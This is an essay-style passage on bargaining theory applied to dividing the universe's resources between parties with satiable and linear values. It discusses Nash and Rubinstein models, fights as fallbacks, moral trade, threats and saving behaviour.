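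Rausser and Simon show that the theorem is fragile. Someone can be more averse than another person to almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer, if they are less averse to gambles that might end in a breakdown or a very bad deal. The Nash solution depends on the shape of each party's value curve between disagreement and the expected deal. This is why the monument builder does better than the party with the square root value. The builder's curve is flat at the top but straight below 40%, while the square root curve bends from the start.

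The theorem also assumes that the deal involves no risk. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion can help a bargainer when an agreement might leave them worse off than no agreement, because others must compensate them for taking the risk. Suppose someone securely holds 1% of the universe, and a partner proposes a venture with a one-in-ten chance of destroying everything they both have. A linear party would join if success gave it more than 1.11%. A party with gradual satiation at 1% would need about 1.21%. No share would be enough for a party with hard satiation at 1%, so a partner who needs its consent must insure its 1% against failure.

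A curve of this kind also combines dislike of gambling with the falling worth of further resources, though one can occur without the other. Volij and Winter separated them by using Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which each extra unit of money is worth the same but people may weigh probabilities cautiously. If both parties are risk-averse in that sense, a change in how cautious they are doesn't affect the Nash division. Volij and Winter's result for two impatient parties who take turns making offers was consistent with this, but their result was very different when talks could break down at random. Yaari's theory can't represent satiation, but these results suggest that a satiable party gets a smaller share mainly because further resources are worth less to it, since caution alone need not reduce its share.

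Some models reverse the theorem. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity*, constructed a solution under which a party benefits from being more risk-averse. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that greater risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff even when both sides know everything about each other. Any claim that satiable values lose in bargaining therefore needs to specify the model.

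### Patience

Someone who needs little may still be in a hurry, and haste has a price of its own. In a model from Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two parties take turns proposing a division, and every rejected offer causes a delay. Let d₁ and d₂ be the fractions of value that remain for each party after one round of delay. If x is the first party's share when it proposes, and z is the second party's share when it proposes, each must offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

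1 − x = d₂z and 1 − z = d₁x.

The first proposer therefore gets x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), and the other party accepts immediately. If each party loses 1% of the value per round, the first proposer gets 50.25%. If the proposer loses 2% per round and the other party loses 1%, the proposer gets 33.6%. If those rates are reversed, the proposer gets 67.1%. As the time between offers approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears, and a party that loses value twice as fast as its opponent gets one third.

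Delay can also impose a fixed loss per round instead of a proportional one, which makes the result much more extreme. If the first proposer loses 0.1% of the stock per round and the other party loses 0.2%, the first proposer gets everything. If their losses are reversed, the first proposer gets only 0.1%.

The percentages for proportional losses assume that both parties value resources linearly. Impatience does much less harm to a party with small needs. Binmore and colleagues show that when offers are very rapid, the parties settle on the division that maximizes the product of their utilities, each raised to the power 1/r, where r is the rate at which that party loses value through delay. Under hard satiation, the satiable party therefore gets the smaller of s and r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ is its own rate and r₂ the linear party's. (Rubinstein assumes that more is always at least slightly better,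 so the satiable party's utility must rise very slightly beyond s.) A party that needs 1% gets the full 1% unless it loses value more than 99 times as fast as its opponent.

Satiable parties also have no general reason to be less patient than linear ones. People who want comfort within their own lifetimes cannot wait long, but someone who cares about the whole future of one nearby galaxy loses almost nothing if talks take a century. A linear party loses every galaxy that drifts out of reach in the meantime, so it may be the less patient of the two.

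The loss from each round of bargaining also depends on distance. Tomasik (2013) points out in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that representatives from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would need 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre by radio. The decisions would take as long to travel back. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first probes leave.

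### When disagreement means a fight

In the models so far, failure to agree is equally bad for both sides, but a stronger party may expect to take nearly everything by force. Tomasik therefore uses each side's chance of winning a fight for the whole reachable universe as its disagreement point. In one of his examples, two ideologies have chances of 20% and 80%, and the frontier of possible compromises is curved, so one side can gain more than the other gives up. The Nash solution leaves the weaker side about 34% satisfied and the stronger about 88%, so both do better than they would expect to by fighting.

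A weak satiable party can do very badly under this assumption. Suppose it needs 1% of the universe, with hard satiation, and has a 0.1% chance of winning a fight that costs nothing. Its disagreement payoff is 0.001, and the linear party's is 0.999. The Nash solution maximises

(100y − 0.001)(0.001 − y).

The satiable party would accept any share above 0.001% of the universe, since 0.001% would satisfy it as much as fighting would on average. The linear party would give up at most 0.1%, which is what it would lose on average by fighting. The solution is halfway between these shares, at about 0.05% of the universe, so the satiable party is only 5% satisfied.

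Now suppose that fighting would also destroy 5% of the stock. The linear party could then expect only 94.9% from a fight, so it would give up as much as 5.1% to avoid one. The satiable party's prospects in a fight are unchanged, because the remaining 95% is still far more than it needs. The midpoint between the most the linear party would give up and the least the satiable party would accept is now about 2.5%, but the satiable party has no use for more than 1%. It therefore gets 1%, and the linear party keeps the other 99%, which is 4.1 points more than it could expect from a fight.

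In general, a satiable party that needs at most a few per cent of the stock gets everything it needs if its chance of winning a fight and the fraction the fight would destroy add up to at least about 2s, twice the share it needs. A party that needs 1% gets it if a fight would destroy 1.9% of the stock, or if the party has a 2% chance of winning a fight that destroys nothing. A party that needs one galaxy out of 20 billion gets it if a fight would destroy two galaxies, or if the party has a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning. A party is left with nothing only if it has no chance of winning and a fight would destroy nothing.

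A satiable party gives up nearly everything even if it is much stronger. Suppose it needs 1% of the universe and has an even chance of winning a fight that destroys no resources. Fighting would win it half of the universe on average but satisfy it only half of the time. Under the Nash solution, it gets 1% and is certain to be satisfied, and the linear party gets the rest. Tomasik similarly argues that a compromise could be vastly better than a chance of winning everything for egoists who want just one immortal copy of themselves.

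Two linear parties have no such gain to divide. If fighting wastes no resources, each is indifferent between its chance of winning the whole stock and a guaranteed share equal to that chance. A party with increasing returns may prefer to fight. In another of Tomasik's examples, someone thinks that a happy brain's value is proportional to the square of its size. To that person, a 50% chance of all the matter is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

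These results depend on the disagreement point. Binmore and colleagues show that if each refusal carries a small risk that talks will end by accident, the parties settle at the Nash solution whose disagreement point is what they would get after the breakdown. But an alternative that a party can choose at any time affects the outcome only if it is better than the deal that party would get anyway. If a stalemate is worth nothing and either side can start a fight that destroys nothing, the linear party can insist on the 99.9% it expects from fighting, which leaves the satiable party with 0.1% of the universe and 10% satisfaction. If fighting destroys 5%, the linear party expects less from it than the 99% it gets by agreement, so the option to fight makes no difference and the satiable party again gets its full 1%.

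Parties may also spend resources on changing what would happen if talks failed. *Bargaining* (2025), a textbook chapter from Open Book Publishers, notes that bargainers have an incentive to divert resources from production to improve their own fallback or worsen their opponent's. If the fallback is the costless fight, a satiable party that needs 1% of the stock and raises its chance of winning from 0.1% to 1% becomes 50% satisfied instead of 5%. Once its chance reaches 2%, it gets all it needs and has no further reason to arm. The linear party can gain at most 1% of the stock, by reducing the other's chance from 2% to zero. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources required, but 1% of the universe is a large gain. If the satiable party needs only one galaxy, the linear party can gain at most one galaxy by eliminating the other's chance of winning.

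All these calculations assume that both sides keep the agreement. A linear party that gives up 1% of the stock to avoid a war may reconsider if the other side later becomes unable to fight.

### More than two parties

Adding satiable parties can increase their combined share if each can veto the entire deal. Suppose n satiable parties, each needing a share s, bargain with one linear party, and no one gets anything unless all agree. The Nash solution gives each satiable party the smaller of s and 1/(n + 1). If each needs 1%, fifty satiable parties together get half of the universe, and ninety-nine get 99%, leaving 1% for the linear party.

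If the ninety-nine form one bloc that values its members' satisfaction equally, the bloc counts as a single party that needs 99%. It gets 50%, and its members are on average only about half satisfied, because they now share one veto instead of having one each. Tomasik suggests that individual egoists might band together to reduce the effort of making many separate deals. That makes sense if none of them could block a deal alone, and an alliance would also raise their chance of winning a fight. But if every party must agree to the deal, they could lose half of what they need by banding together.

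Predictions are less reliable with more than two parties. Binmore and colleagues report an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If a one-round delay destroys no more than half of the cake's value, any division can be an equilibrium. Treutlein adds that some members of a group can sometimes do better by leaving a compromise based on the Nash solution and making their own. A linear party might then choose the satiable partners whose agreement takes the fewest resources and leave out the others.

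### Hiding or changing one's values

Bargainers may be tempted to conceal a steeply bending utility curve if it can weaken their position. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers parties who state their own utilities before the Nash solution divides a single good between them. If they may claim only constant or diminishing returns, each does best to claim a linear utility, whatever the other claims, so both do this and split the good equally. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies the corresponding game with several goods.

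How much a party gains from lying depends on how it satiates. With gradual satiation at 30%, lying raises its true u from 0.69 to 0.81. With gradual satiation at 1%, lying raises its satisfaction from 99% to 100%, and with hard satiation at 1%, it gains nothing. The harm to an honest linear party is much larger. If a satiable party that needs 1% claims to be linear, the linear party's share falls from 99% to 50%. Because the parties that gain least from lying can do the most harm, a linear party has good reason to spend resources on reliable inspection.

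Weak parties have a stronger motive to pass as linear. In the costless fight with a 0.1% chance of winning, a satiable party that does so can refuse any share below 0.1%, because a truly linear party would expect that much from fighting. The lie raises its satisfaction from 5% to 10%. However, it leaves the opponent with almost no reason to prefer a deal, and a slight mistake about either side's strength could start a war.

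The advice to claim a linear value is based on the Nash solution and doesn't apply to every negotiation. In a simple model with incomplete information, Osborne found that a bargainer may want to take an action that makes them look more risk-averse than they are.

A party can't successfully lie about its values if the other side can inspect them, for instance by reading the code that determines its decisions. But if it can rewrite its values, it could make the false claim true. A satiable party that needs 1% of the universe might give itself a new desire for every further star, 99% as strong as its desire for the stars it needs. It would still use its first 1% for the old aim, which would remain slightly more important, but it would bargain almost exactly like a linear party. In the costless fight, this would raise the satisfaction of its old aim from 5% to almost 10%. If disagreement left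 both sides with nothing, the party would receive half of the universe, using 1% of the universe for its old aim and 49% for the new desire.

A party with linear values would gain nothing by becoming risk-loving. Volij and Winter note that when two risk-loving parties divide a dollar, the Nash solution is a coin toss for all of it, however much they love risk. A risk-loving party facing a linear one would also get an even chance of the whole, which is half on average.

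Changing one's values is an unusually credible commitment. Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that irreversibly limits an agent's later choices, and like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often make one. If only one side can commit itself to holding out for a certain share, the other does best to accept what remains. If both sides commit at once and each demands 60%, neither gets anything. Binmore and colleagues cite a model by Vincent Crawford in which the loss from backing down is uncertain. Talks in this model can end in deadlock, and increasing the loss doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely. Forethought warns that groups could also modify themselves to make threats, which can do much more harm than a tough demand for stars.

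A linear party could protect itself by agreeing to bargain only on the basis of the values others held on some earlier date, before they had a reason to change them. It would then need reliable records of past values as well as a way to inspect present ones. Satiable parties with small needs and a reasonable fallback could accept this condition without losing anything, since they would get all they need anyway. Parties in the middle of the table, with satiation points around 20% or 30%, would have the most reason to refuse.

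## Trade between values that want different resources

In the models so far, every galaxy is equally valuable, but people with different aims may value them differently. Someone who wants Earth to stay green and its people to live well has little use for matter a billion light years away, while someone who wants as much happiness as possible can create it anywhere and can wait for it. If each takes the resources they care about most, both may get nearly everything they want.

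### Everything except the Milky Way

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that tries to do what is morally right and finds that morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient source of pleasure. Bostrom preferred a compromise in which humans and animals keep the Milky Way and hedonium fills the other galaxies, which he numbered at a hundred billion. He thought this would be nearly as good "in fractional terms".

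Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant because Bostrom's choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might leave 10^24 thriving beings instead of 10^45 even happier ones. Haggstrom compares the talk of fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive, though he admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

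This is a good objection to someone who already controls everything and gives up a galaxy for nothing, but it is much weaker when they get something in return. For a linear value, giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the rest by more than about one in a hundred billion. Avoiding a war with the people who live in the Milky Way would surely raise it by more than that.

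Others have since proposed similar divisions. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, would preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimise the rest of the cosmos for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be and suggest that that remainder could be divided among several moral views. They also see the preserve as a hedge, because Earth would still be there if a machine misunderstood its instructions and filled the rest of the cosmos with worthless smiley faces. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses machine minds that could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. It considers giving such minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. This would be about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, and perhaps more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary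 human perspective.

Keeping them far apart doesn't reconcile every pair of views. Someone who wants the whole cosmos to remain a nature preserve, a view that Baum and Owe discuss and doubt, objects to hedonium even in the farthest galaxy.

### Moral trade

Bostrom's compromise has a single decision-maker. In a 2025 version by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, separate groups reach the same division by trading. In their example, most people have fairly common-sense ethical views and a smaller group is total utilitarian. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, and each group gets a future very close to the best it can imagine. This might work even if one group were a tiny minority.

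In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for any trade made possible by differences in moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters much more to them. People with opposite aims can also trade. Two colleagues about to give $1,000 each to opposing sides of a gun control campaign can send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, if both prefer that to having their donations cancel out. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, formalises such exchanges and distinguishes moral tastes from tastes in consumption.

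Forethought expects that several reasons for trade will remain however far technology advances. Some groups may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their star, others may care about the solar system in particular, and others may want resources soon, for people alive now. Some may also be less willing to take risks that nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. MacAskill mostly has in mind a bargain made before widespread space settlement, so the parties would trade claims and options on galaxies that nobody had reached.

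A satiable party might trade claims to distant galaxies for nearby ones to protect itself against the risk of aliens. Suppose it needs 100 galaxies. It owns 50 nearby ones outright and has claims to a million distant ones, but there is an even chance that aliens occupy all of the distant ones. Under hard satiation, its expected satisfaction is 75%. With 50 more nearby galaxies it would be certain of 100%, so it would give up all its distant claims to get them.

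Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people whose values have diminishing returns will trade away most of their resources to people with linear values, partly for this reason. But a satiable party may have to give up far less than it would be willing to. A linear owner values each distant claim at half a galaxy, so it would trade 50 nearby galaxies for anything over 100 claims. If several such owners compete, the satiable party gives up only about 100 claims and keeps the other 999,900, for which it has no use. It might give them away or leave them idle, so trade alone doesn't guarantee that linear values end up with nearly everything.

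### The allocation in *Stratified Utopia*

The essay *Stratified Utopia* works out the optimistic case in most detail. It distinguishes "mundane" values, which human-scale quantities can satisfy, from "exotic" values, which are linear. Mundane values favour the near future and physical reality, while exotic values give equal weight to all times and to simulated and biological minds. Mundane values are for "proximal" resources, meaning those near Earth and in roughly the next million years, whereas exotic values can use "distal" ones.

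Let x be the fraction of proximal resources that goes to exotic values, and y the fraction of distal resources that does. The essay gives the two sides these utilities:

- mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- exotic: x + 100y

The mundane side cares a hundred times as much about proximal resources as about distal ones, and the other side has the opposite preference. If they split both kinds equally, each scores 50.5 out of 101. If the mundane side then swaps its distal half for the other side's proximal half, each scores 100, or 99% satisfaction. With the equal split as the disagreement point, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions select this swap.

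Neither party in this example has satiable values, although the essay describes mundane values as satiable. Both utilities are linear, and the mundane side would still gain a point from taking every distant galaxy. The result comes entirely from the difference in tastes. If both sides cared equally about the two kinds of resource, no swap could help either of them.

The swap can also work when one side is much more powerful than the other. If the alternative to agreement is a winner-take-all fight that uses up no resources, the Nash solution still gives the mundane side all the proximal resources as long as that side has at least a 2% chance of winning. With a 1% chance, it gets about 51% of them.

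The essay puts the probability of something like a stratified utopia at about 5%, by multiplying rough estimates for four premises:

| Premise | Estimate | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% | Humanity may die out first, or conflict may produce an outcome that is terrible for everyone |
| Mundane and exotic values dominate, with comparable influence | 50% | One value may take everything, or AIs with alien aims may compete for the stars |
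| The two kinds of value still want different resources | 45% | Reflection or competition may make mundane values want distant galaxies too |
| The division lasts | 30% | Contracts may be unenforceable, and attack may be easier than defence |

The author calls the multiplication naive and says the figure could easily shift. The second premise is stricter than the example requires, because the mundane side needs so little power there. The fourth premise lowers the product most. If the division were certain to last, the product would be 17%. The figure concerns only one arrangement, so it isn't an estimate of how often satiable values get what they need. Someone who wants one flourishing galaxy, no matter which, could get it without any stratification.

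The third premise bears most directly on satiation. Some mundane attachments are tied to particular places, since no simulated Jerusalem, Mecca or Ganges would satisfy the people who hold those places sacred. Conversely, someone with modest wants might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then compete for distant galaxies that the person has no use for. The essay also raises the concern that aliens could leave humanity with only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, too few to satisfy mundane values. That would be a problem only for mundane values that need far more resources than the essay's own examples, which include raising children and weekend parties.

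Resources could also be divided by time instead of distance, with mundane values getting the whole universe for a million years and exotic values getting everything afterwards. The essay rejects this because people who want little may still want it to last, and they would know that their descendants and sacred places would be gone when that period ended.

In the comments, one reader complained that the essay reasons backwards from an attractive future to arguments for it, which the author conceded. The reader expected a real war to end with one side taking everything, and thought the proposed utopia would waste more than 90% of the universe's value. The reader also said that some people's utopias are abhorrent to others, since one person sees wild nature as a pit of suffering and another would find life under AI management torture. The author replied that people who worry about suffering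 in nature usually care about its total amount, so they care far more about the distant resources, but had no answer for someone who cares only about whether there is any suffering on Earth. The author also gave the example of the Temple Mount, where some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish temple and others would mourn the loss of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Spare galaxies don't resolve this conflict because both groups want the same site.

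### Why it matters when the parties bargain

People's tastes may also differ less once they are rich. Forethought points out that if bargaining took place now, people with one strong satiable want and a weak linear one might get most of what they want with few resources. Once they are rich, they would bargain as linear parties.

The mixed value u = min(y/s, 1) + εy shows the size of the effect. Let the satiation point s be 1% of the universe and the weight ε of the linear want be 0.1. Suppose the holder of this value bargains with a linear party, and neither gets anything if talks fail. The Nash solution gives the holder 1%. Now suppose the holder already owns that 1% securely, and the two parties bargain over the other 99%, which neither can use without the other's consent. Only the holder's linear want is now at stake, so the parties split the 99% equally.

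| When they bargain | Mixed party's share | Mixed party's satisfaction | Linear party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the mixed party is poor | 1% | 91% | 99% |
| Once it owns the 1% it needs most | 50.5% | 95.5% | 49.5% |

The late bargain would be the same if ε were a billionth, because the Nash solution does not depend on the scale of a party's utility. A desire too weak to affect the early bargain can therefore get the mixed party half the universe in the late one. The linear party loses half of what it could have had, while the mixed party gains less than five points of satisfaction.

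So linear parties have a strong reason to settle early, and mixed parties have only a weak reason to wait. If waiting gives the mixed party more than about a 5% risk of ending up with nothing, it does better to accept its 1% now. But if it is confident of becoming rich anyway, a small bonus from the linear party won't persuade it to settle early. Resources beyond the first 1% satisfy only its weak linear want, and matching the later bargain would take the full 50.5%.

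An early bargain also has to bind people who will later regret it. Once the mixed party has its 1%, it will wish it had held out for more, even if its values haven't changed.

### Two linear views

Two parties gain less from trade if they both value resources linearly and don't care where the resources are. Suppose one wants pleasure, the other wants freedom, and each has a galaxy. Each could adjust its galaxy to suit the other a little better. Forethought calculates that even if both galaxies ended up 99.999% ideal by both standards, each party would only double the value it had.

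That ceiling also applies to views that want different resources. The swap in *Stratified Utopia* doesn't quite double either side's score. But the swap only requires a change of owners, whereas the two galaxy owners have to find a single use of matter that is nearly ideal for both. Forethought doubts that such a use usually exists. Multiplying value a hundredfold this way would require a hundred different views to all find the same use nearly ideal.

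People with similar values may have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but are devoted to different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

Trade can still produce large gains when everyone places some value on the same good. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as flourishing civilisations, and places almost no value on copies of anyone else. Without trade, each person fills their own galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own values.

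Each person would do better still if everyone else switched and they didn't. A contract that requires unanimous consent fails if one person refuses, while one that requires 90% gives everyone a reason to hold out and hope that enough others sign. People could even change their own values so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore has more confidence in governments that can tax than in voluntary contracts. The gain also disappears if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of how much good it does, which Forethought thinks is roughly how people behave now.

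The resources a party controls before any trade therefore matter much more to a linear view than to a satiable one with small needs.

### What secures a trade and what undoes it

Victoria has to trust both that Paul has really given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so without the deal. Ord calls these factual trust and counterfactual trust. Inspections can help with factual trust, and so can having each party deposit money that they forfeit if they break the deal. Contract law can do little about counterfactual trust.

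Both problems would arise in a division of the cosmos. A satiable party can give up its distant claims in a day, but in return the linear party must leave the Milky Way alone for billions of years. The satiable party would therefore fulfill its side of the deal first and then depend on the other's restraint. It could reduce the danger by releasing its claims in stages, though after the last stage it would have nothing left to withhold.

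Counterfactual trust, or confidence that a party would have acted differently without the deal, is hardest to establish when the parties' wants are most compatible. A linear party has no reason to pay others to stay out of galaxies they never meant to visit. If those others had a recognised legal claim to the galaxies, the linear party would need their consent whatever they intended. Without such a claim, a satiable party might start settling distant galaxies just so that others would pay it to stop. Ord describes the same perverse incentive in someone who starts eating meat in the hope of being paid to give it up.

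Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad and negotiation costs tiny. *Stratified Utopia* expects a division to last longer if an AI capable of credible commitments controls the resources, but its 30% estimate for persistence reflects the possibility that a party whose values change will try to take back what it gave up. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers such an arrangement easier to describe than to keep stable. It suggests creating a large majority of machine minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to design successors that do the same, but asks whether engineering their consent would be wrong. If this worked, the arrangement would need no outside enforcement, because the minds strong enough to break it would want to uphold it.

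Concentrated power can prevent trade. As Tomasik notes, compromises inevitably give more weight to those with more power, and if no powerful person holds a value, its supporters have nothing to offer. *Stratified Utopia* describes rule by a single autocrat with both mundane and exotic values as one way its division could come about, since such a person would allocate resources much as two traders would. But an autocrat who held only one of these kinds of values would have no reason to divide the resources. Forethought's hopes for trade depend on at least about one person in a million, weighted by power, coming to hold the correct moral view and acting on it. With today's population that would be about 8,000 people, so a ruling group of a few dozen could easily include no one who holds that view.

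Majority rule can also block trades that would take almost nothing from the majority. Forethought worries that a majority might ban the things a minority values most, and compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as bans on the best goods money can buy. A majority that cares only about Earth could still vote to prohibit hedonium in galaxies it will never see. The linear party would then own almost all the matter but be unable to turn it into hedonium, so its large share would bring it little satisfaction.

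### Threats

Trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never met, but a threat can leave its target worse off whether the target gives in or refuses. One party commits itself to making the world worse by the target's standards unless the target gives something up. The target loses resources if it gives in, and if it refuses and the other party carries out the threat, something the target abhors comes into existence. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

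Threats are more dangerous to some satiable values than to linear ones, even though satiable values need few resources. Suppose that people use 0.01% of the endowment, or two million galaxies, to carry out threats, and that everything else goes well. A linear view that weighs goods and bads equally still achieves 99.98% of what it could. But some satiable views count goods and bads separately, with equal bounds that a few star systems are enough to reach. On such a view, this future reaches both bounds, so the good and bad cancel out and its net value is zero.

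Forethought's verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly great future follow this pattern:

| Moral view | If a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats | If nobody carries out such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, bads subtracted first but weighted heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
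| Bounded above, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | More hopeful |
| Unbounded, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view can share resources with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Unbounded, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely, with the same exception |

The optimistic case for satiable values is therefore strongest where nobody can profit from threats. Forethought would make considerable sacrifices to prevent threats, but it doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable. Groups that expected to gain a lot from making threats would have little reason to agree to it.

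## Growth when property is secure

Suppose reliable courts prevent threats, theft and war, and every holder keeps what it owns for as long as it likes. Shares of wealth can still diverge, because some holders save more than others. Take two parties with equal wealth and a return of 5% a year. The saver reinvests its whole return, while the spender keeps its capital and spends the whole return on its aims. After 100 years the saver has 131.5 times its original wealth. The spender still has what it started with, which is now 0.75% of the total, and after 200 years its share is 0.006%.

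The spender has lost nothing in absolute terms, and if its capital already met its needs, it still does. But a falling share of wealth hurts anyone who still has to buy things. Total wealth has grown 66-fold over the century, and the price of anything in fixed supply may have grown with it. If the spender rents a nature reserve and the rent keeps pace with total wealth, it could end the century able to afford only a sixty-sixth of the reserve. Owning the reserve avoids this, so a satiable party does better to own the thing it wants than to own money. If votes follow wealth, as they do among a company's shareholders, the spender's share of the votes also falls from half to less than 1%, and the saver can rewrite the rules that protect the spender's property.

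Suppose the courts later fail, and the two must bargain under the threat of a war that would destroy nothing, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the wealth. The spender needs everything it owns. The Nash solution would leave it 75% satisfied at the start and just over 50% satisfied after a century. Its satisfaction never drops below half, however much the saver grows, because the fraction of the total that the spender needs shrinks as fast as its chance of winning. If war is destructive, the saver's growth makes the spender safer. At the start, the spender would keep everything it needs only if a war would destroy at least half of all wealth, but after a century the threat of losing 0.75% is enough.

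The spender's share fell because it spent its whole return, which a bounded need doesn't require. If it instead needs only 1% of its original wealth each year and reinvests the rest of its return, then after a century it has 105 times its original wealth and 44% of the total. Its share barely changes after that, because the fixed need has become negligible relative to its wealth. Its values don't determine what it does with a surplus it has no use for, but a little caution about bad years would be enough to make it reinvest.

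### How much a holder saves

The standard account of saving goes back to the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. In its modern form, a holder's spending grows each year at the rate

(r − ρ)/γ.

Here r is the return on savings and ρ is impatience, the rate at which the holder discounts benefits merely because they come later. The curvature γ is the percentage by which the worth of one more unit of spending falls when spending rises by 1%. A unit saved for a year grows by r, but the holder discounts the result by ρ. The holder therefore gains by shifting spending into the future until the worth of an extra unit is falling by r − ρ a year, which happens when spending rises by (r − ρ)/γ a year. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, derives a spending formula for a much richer model. That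 formula gives the same rule if beliefs are correct, the interest rate is constant and nobody compares themselves with others.

A linear value has γ = 0 and the square root value has γ = ½. At γ = 1 the value is logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount and there is no ceiling. Any constant γ above 1 implies a ceiling. At γ = 4, multiplying spending by ten removes 99.9% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so this value is satiable for practical purposes.

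The table assumes a return of 5%, compounded continuously.

| Value | γ | Impatience ρ | Fraction of wealth spent each year | Growth of wealth | Wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1% | None yet | 5% | 148 times |
| Linear | 0 | 6% | All of it at once | – | Nothing |
| Square root | ½ | 1% | None yet | 5% | 148 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 55 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 4% | 4% | 1% | 2.7 times |
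| With a ceiling | 4 | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2.7 times |
| With a ceiling | 4 | 0% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 3.5 times |

Curvature makes a large difference between equally patient holders. With ρ at 1%, the logarithmic holder ends the century twenty times richer than the holder with γ = 4. But a linear holder does no better than one with a square root value, because at these rates everyone with a γ below 0.8 wants spending to grow faster than wealth can, and so postpones it for as long as possible. A linear value also doesn't protect against impatience. A linear holder who discounts the future at 6% would rather spend now than invest at 5%, and so spends everything in the first year.

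Gradual satiation differs from every row in the table because its curvature rises as its holder gets richer. Suppose a year's spending c has the value 1 − e^(−c/k), where k sets the scale of the need. The curvature is then c/k, so the rule gives a growth rate of (r − ρ)k/c, which means spending rises by the same amount, (r − ρ)k, every year. With r at 5% and ρ at 1%, a holder who starts by spending k a year spends 5k a year a century later. The value of a year's spending rises from 63% to 99.3% of its upper limit. Over that century the holder's wealth little more than triples, while the logarithmic holder's wealth grows 55-fold.

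In his own paper, Ramsey assumed satiation in the form of a highest rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. He worked out how fast a nation that did not discount the future should save to approach it. Once there, the nation would have no reason to save any more.

### When the return depends on who saves

A small saver can take a 5% return as given, but a saver who comes to own most of the capital drives the return down. In a world without growth, the return falls until the most patient holder no longer wants to save more, which happens when r equals that holder's ρ. Everyone else is more impatient, so r − ρ is negative for them, and they run down their wealth whatever the curvature of their utility. Ramsey guessed in 1928 that society would end up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady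 State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

Curvature affects only how quickly the losing holders' spending falls. Suppose the return has settled at 1% and a holder discounts the future at 3%. With γ = 1, its spending falls by 2% a year and halves in 35 years. With γ = 4, it falls by 0.5% a year and halves in 139 years. In a stagnant economy, a strongly curved value therefore mildly protects a holder from its own impatience.

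In a growing economy, curvature helps determine who ends up with almost everything. If total resources grow at a rate g, a holder keeps pace only if (r − ρ)/γ is at least g, or r is at least ρ + γg. The return r eventually settles at the lowest value of ρ + γg that any holder has, and everyone else's share shrinks towards zero. Compare a patient holder whose utility has a ceiling, with ρ = 1% and γ = 4, and an impatient logarithmic holder, with ρ = 4% and γ = 1. If the economy grows by 2% a year, their values of ρ + γg are 9% and 6%, so the logarithmic holder ends up with almost everything. At 0.5% growth the values are 3% and 4.5%, so the patient holder does. The two values are equal at 1% growth.

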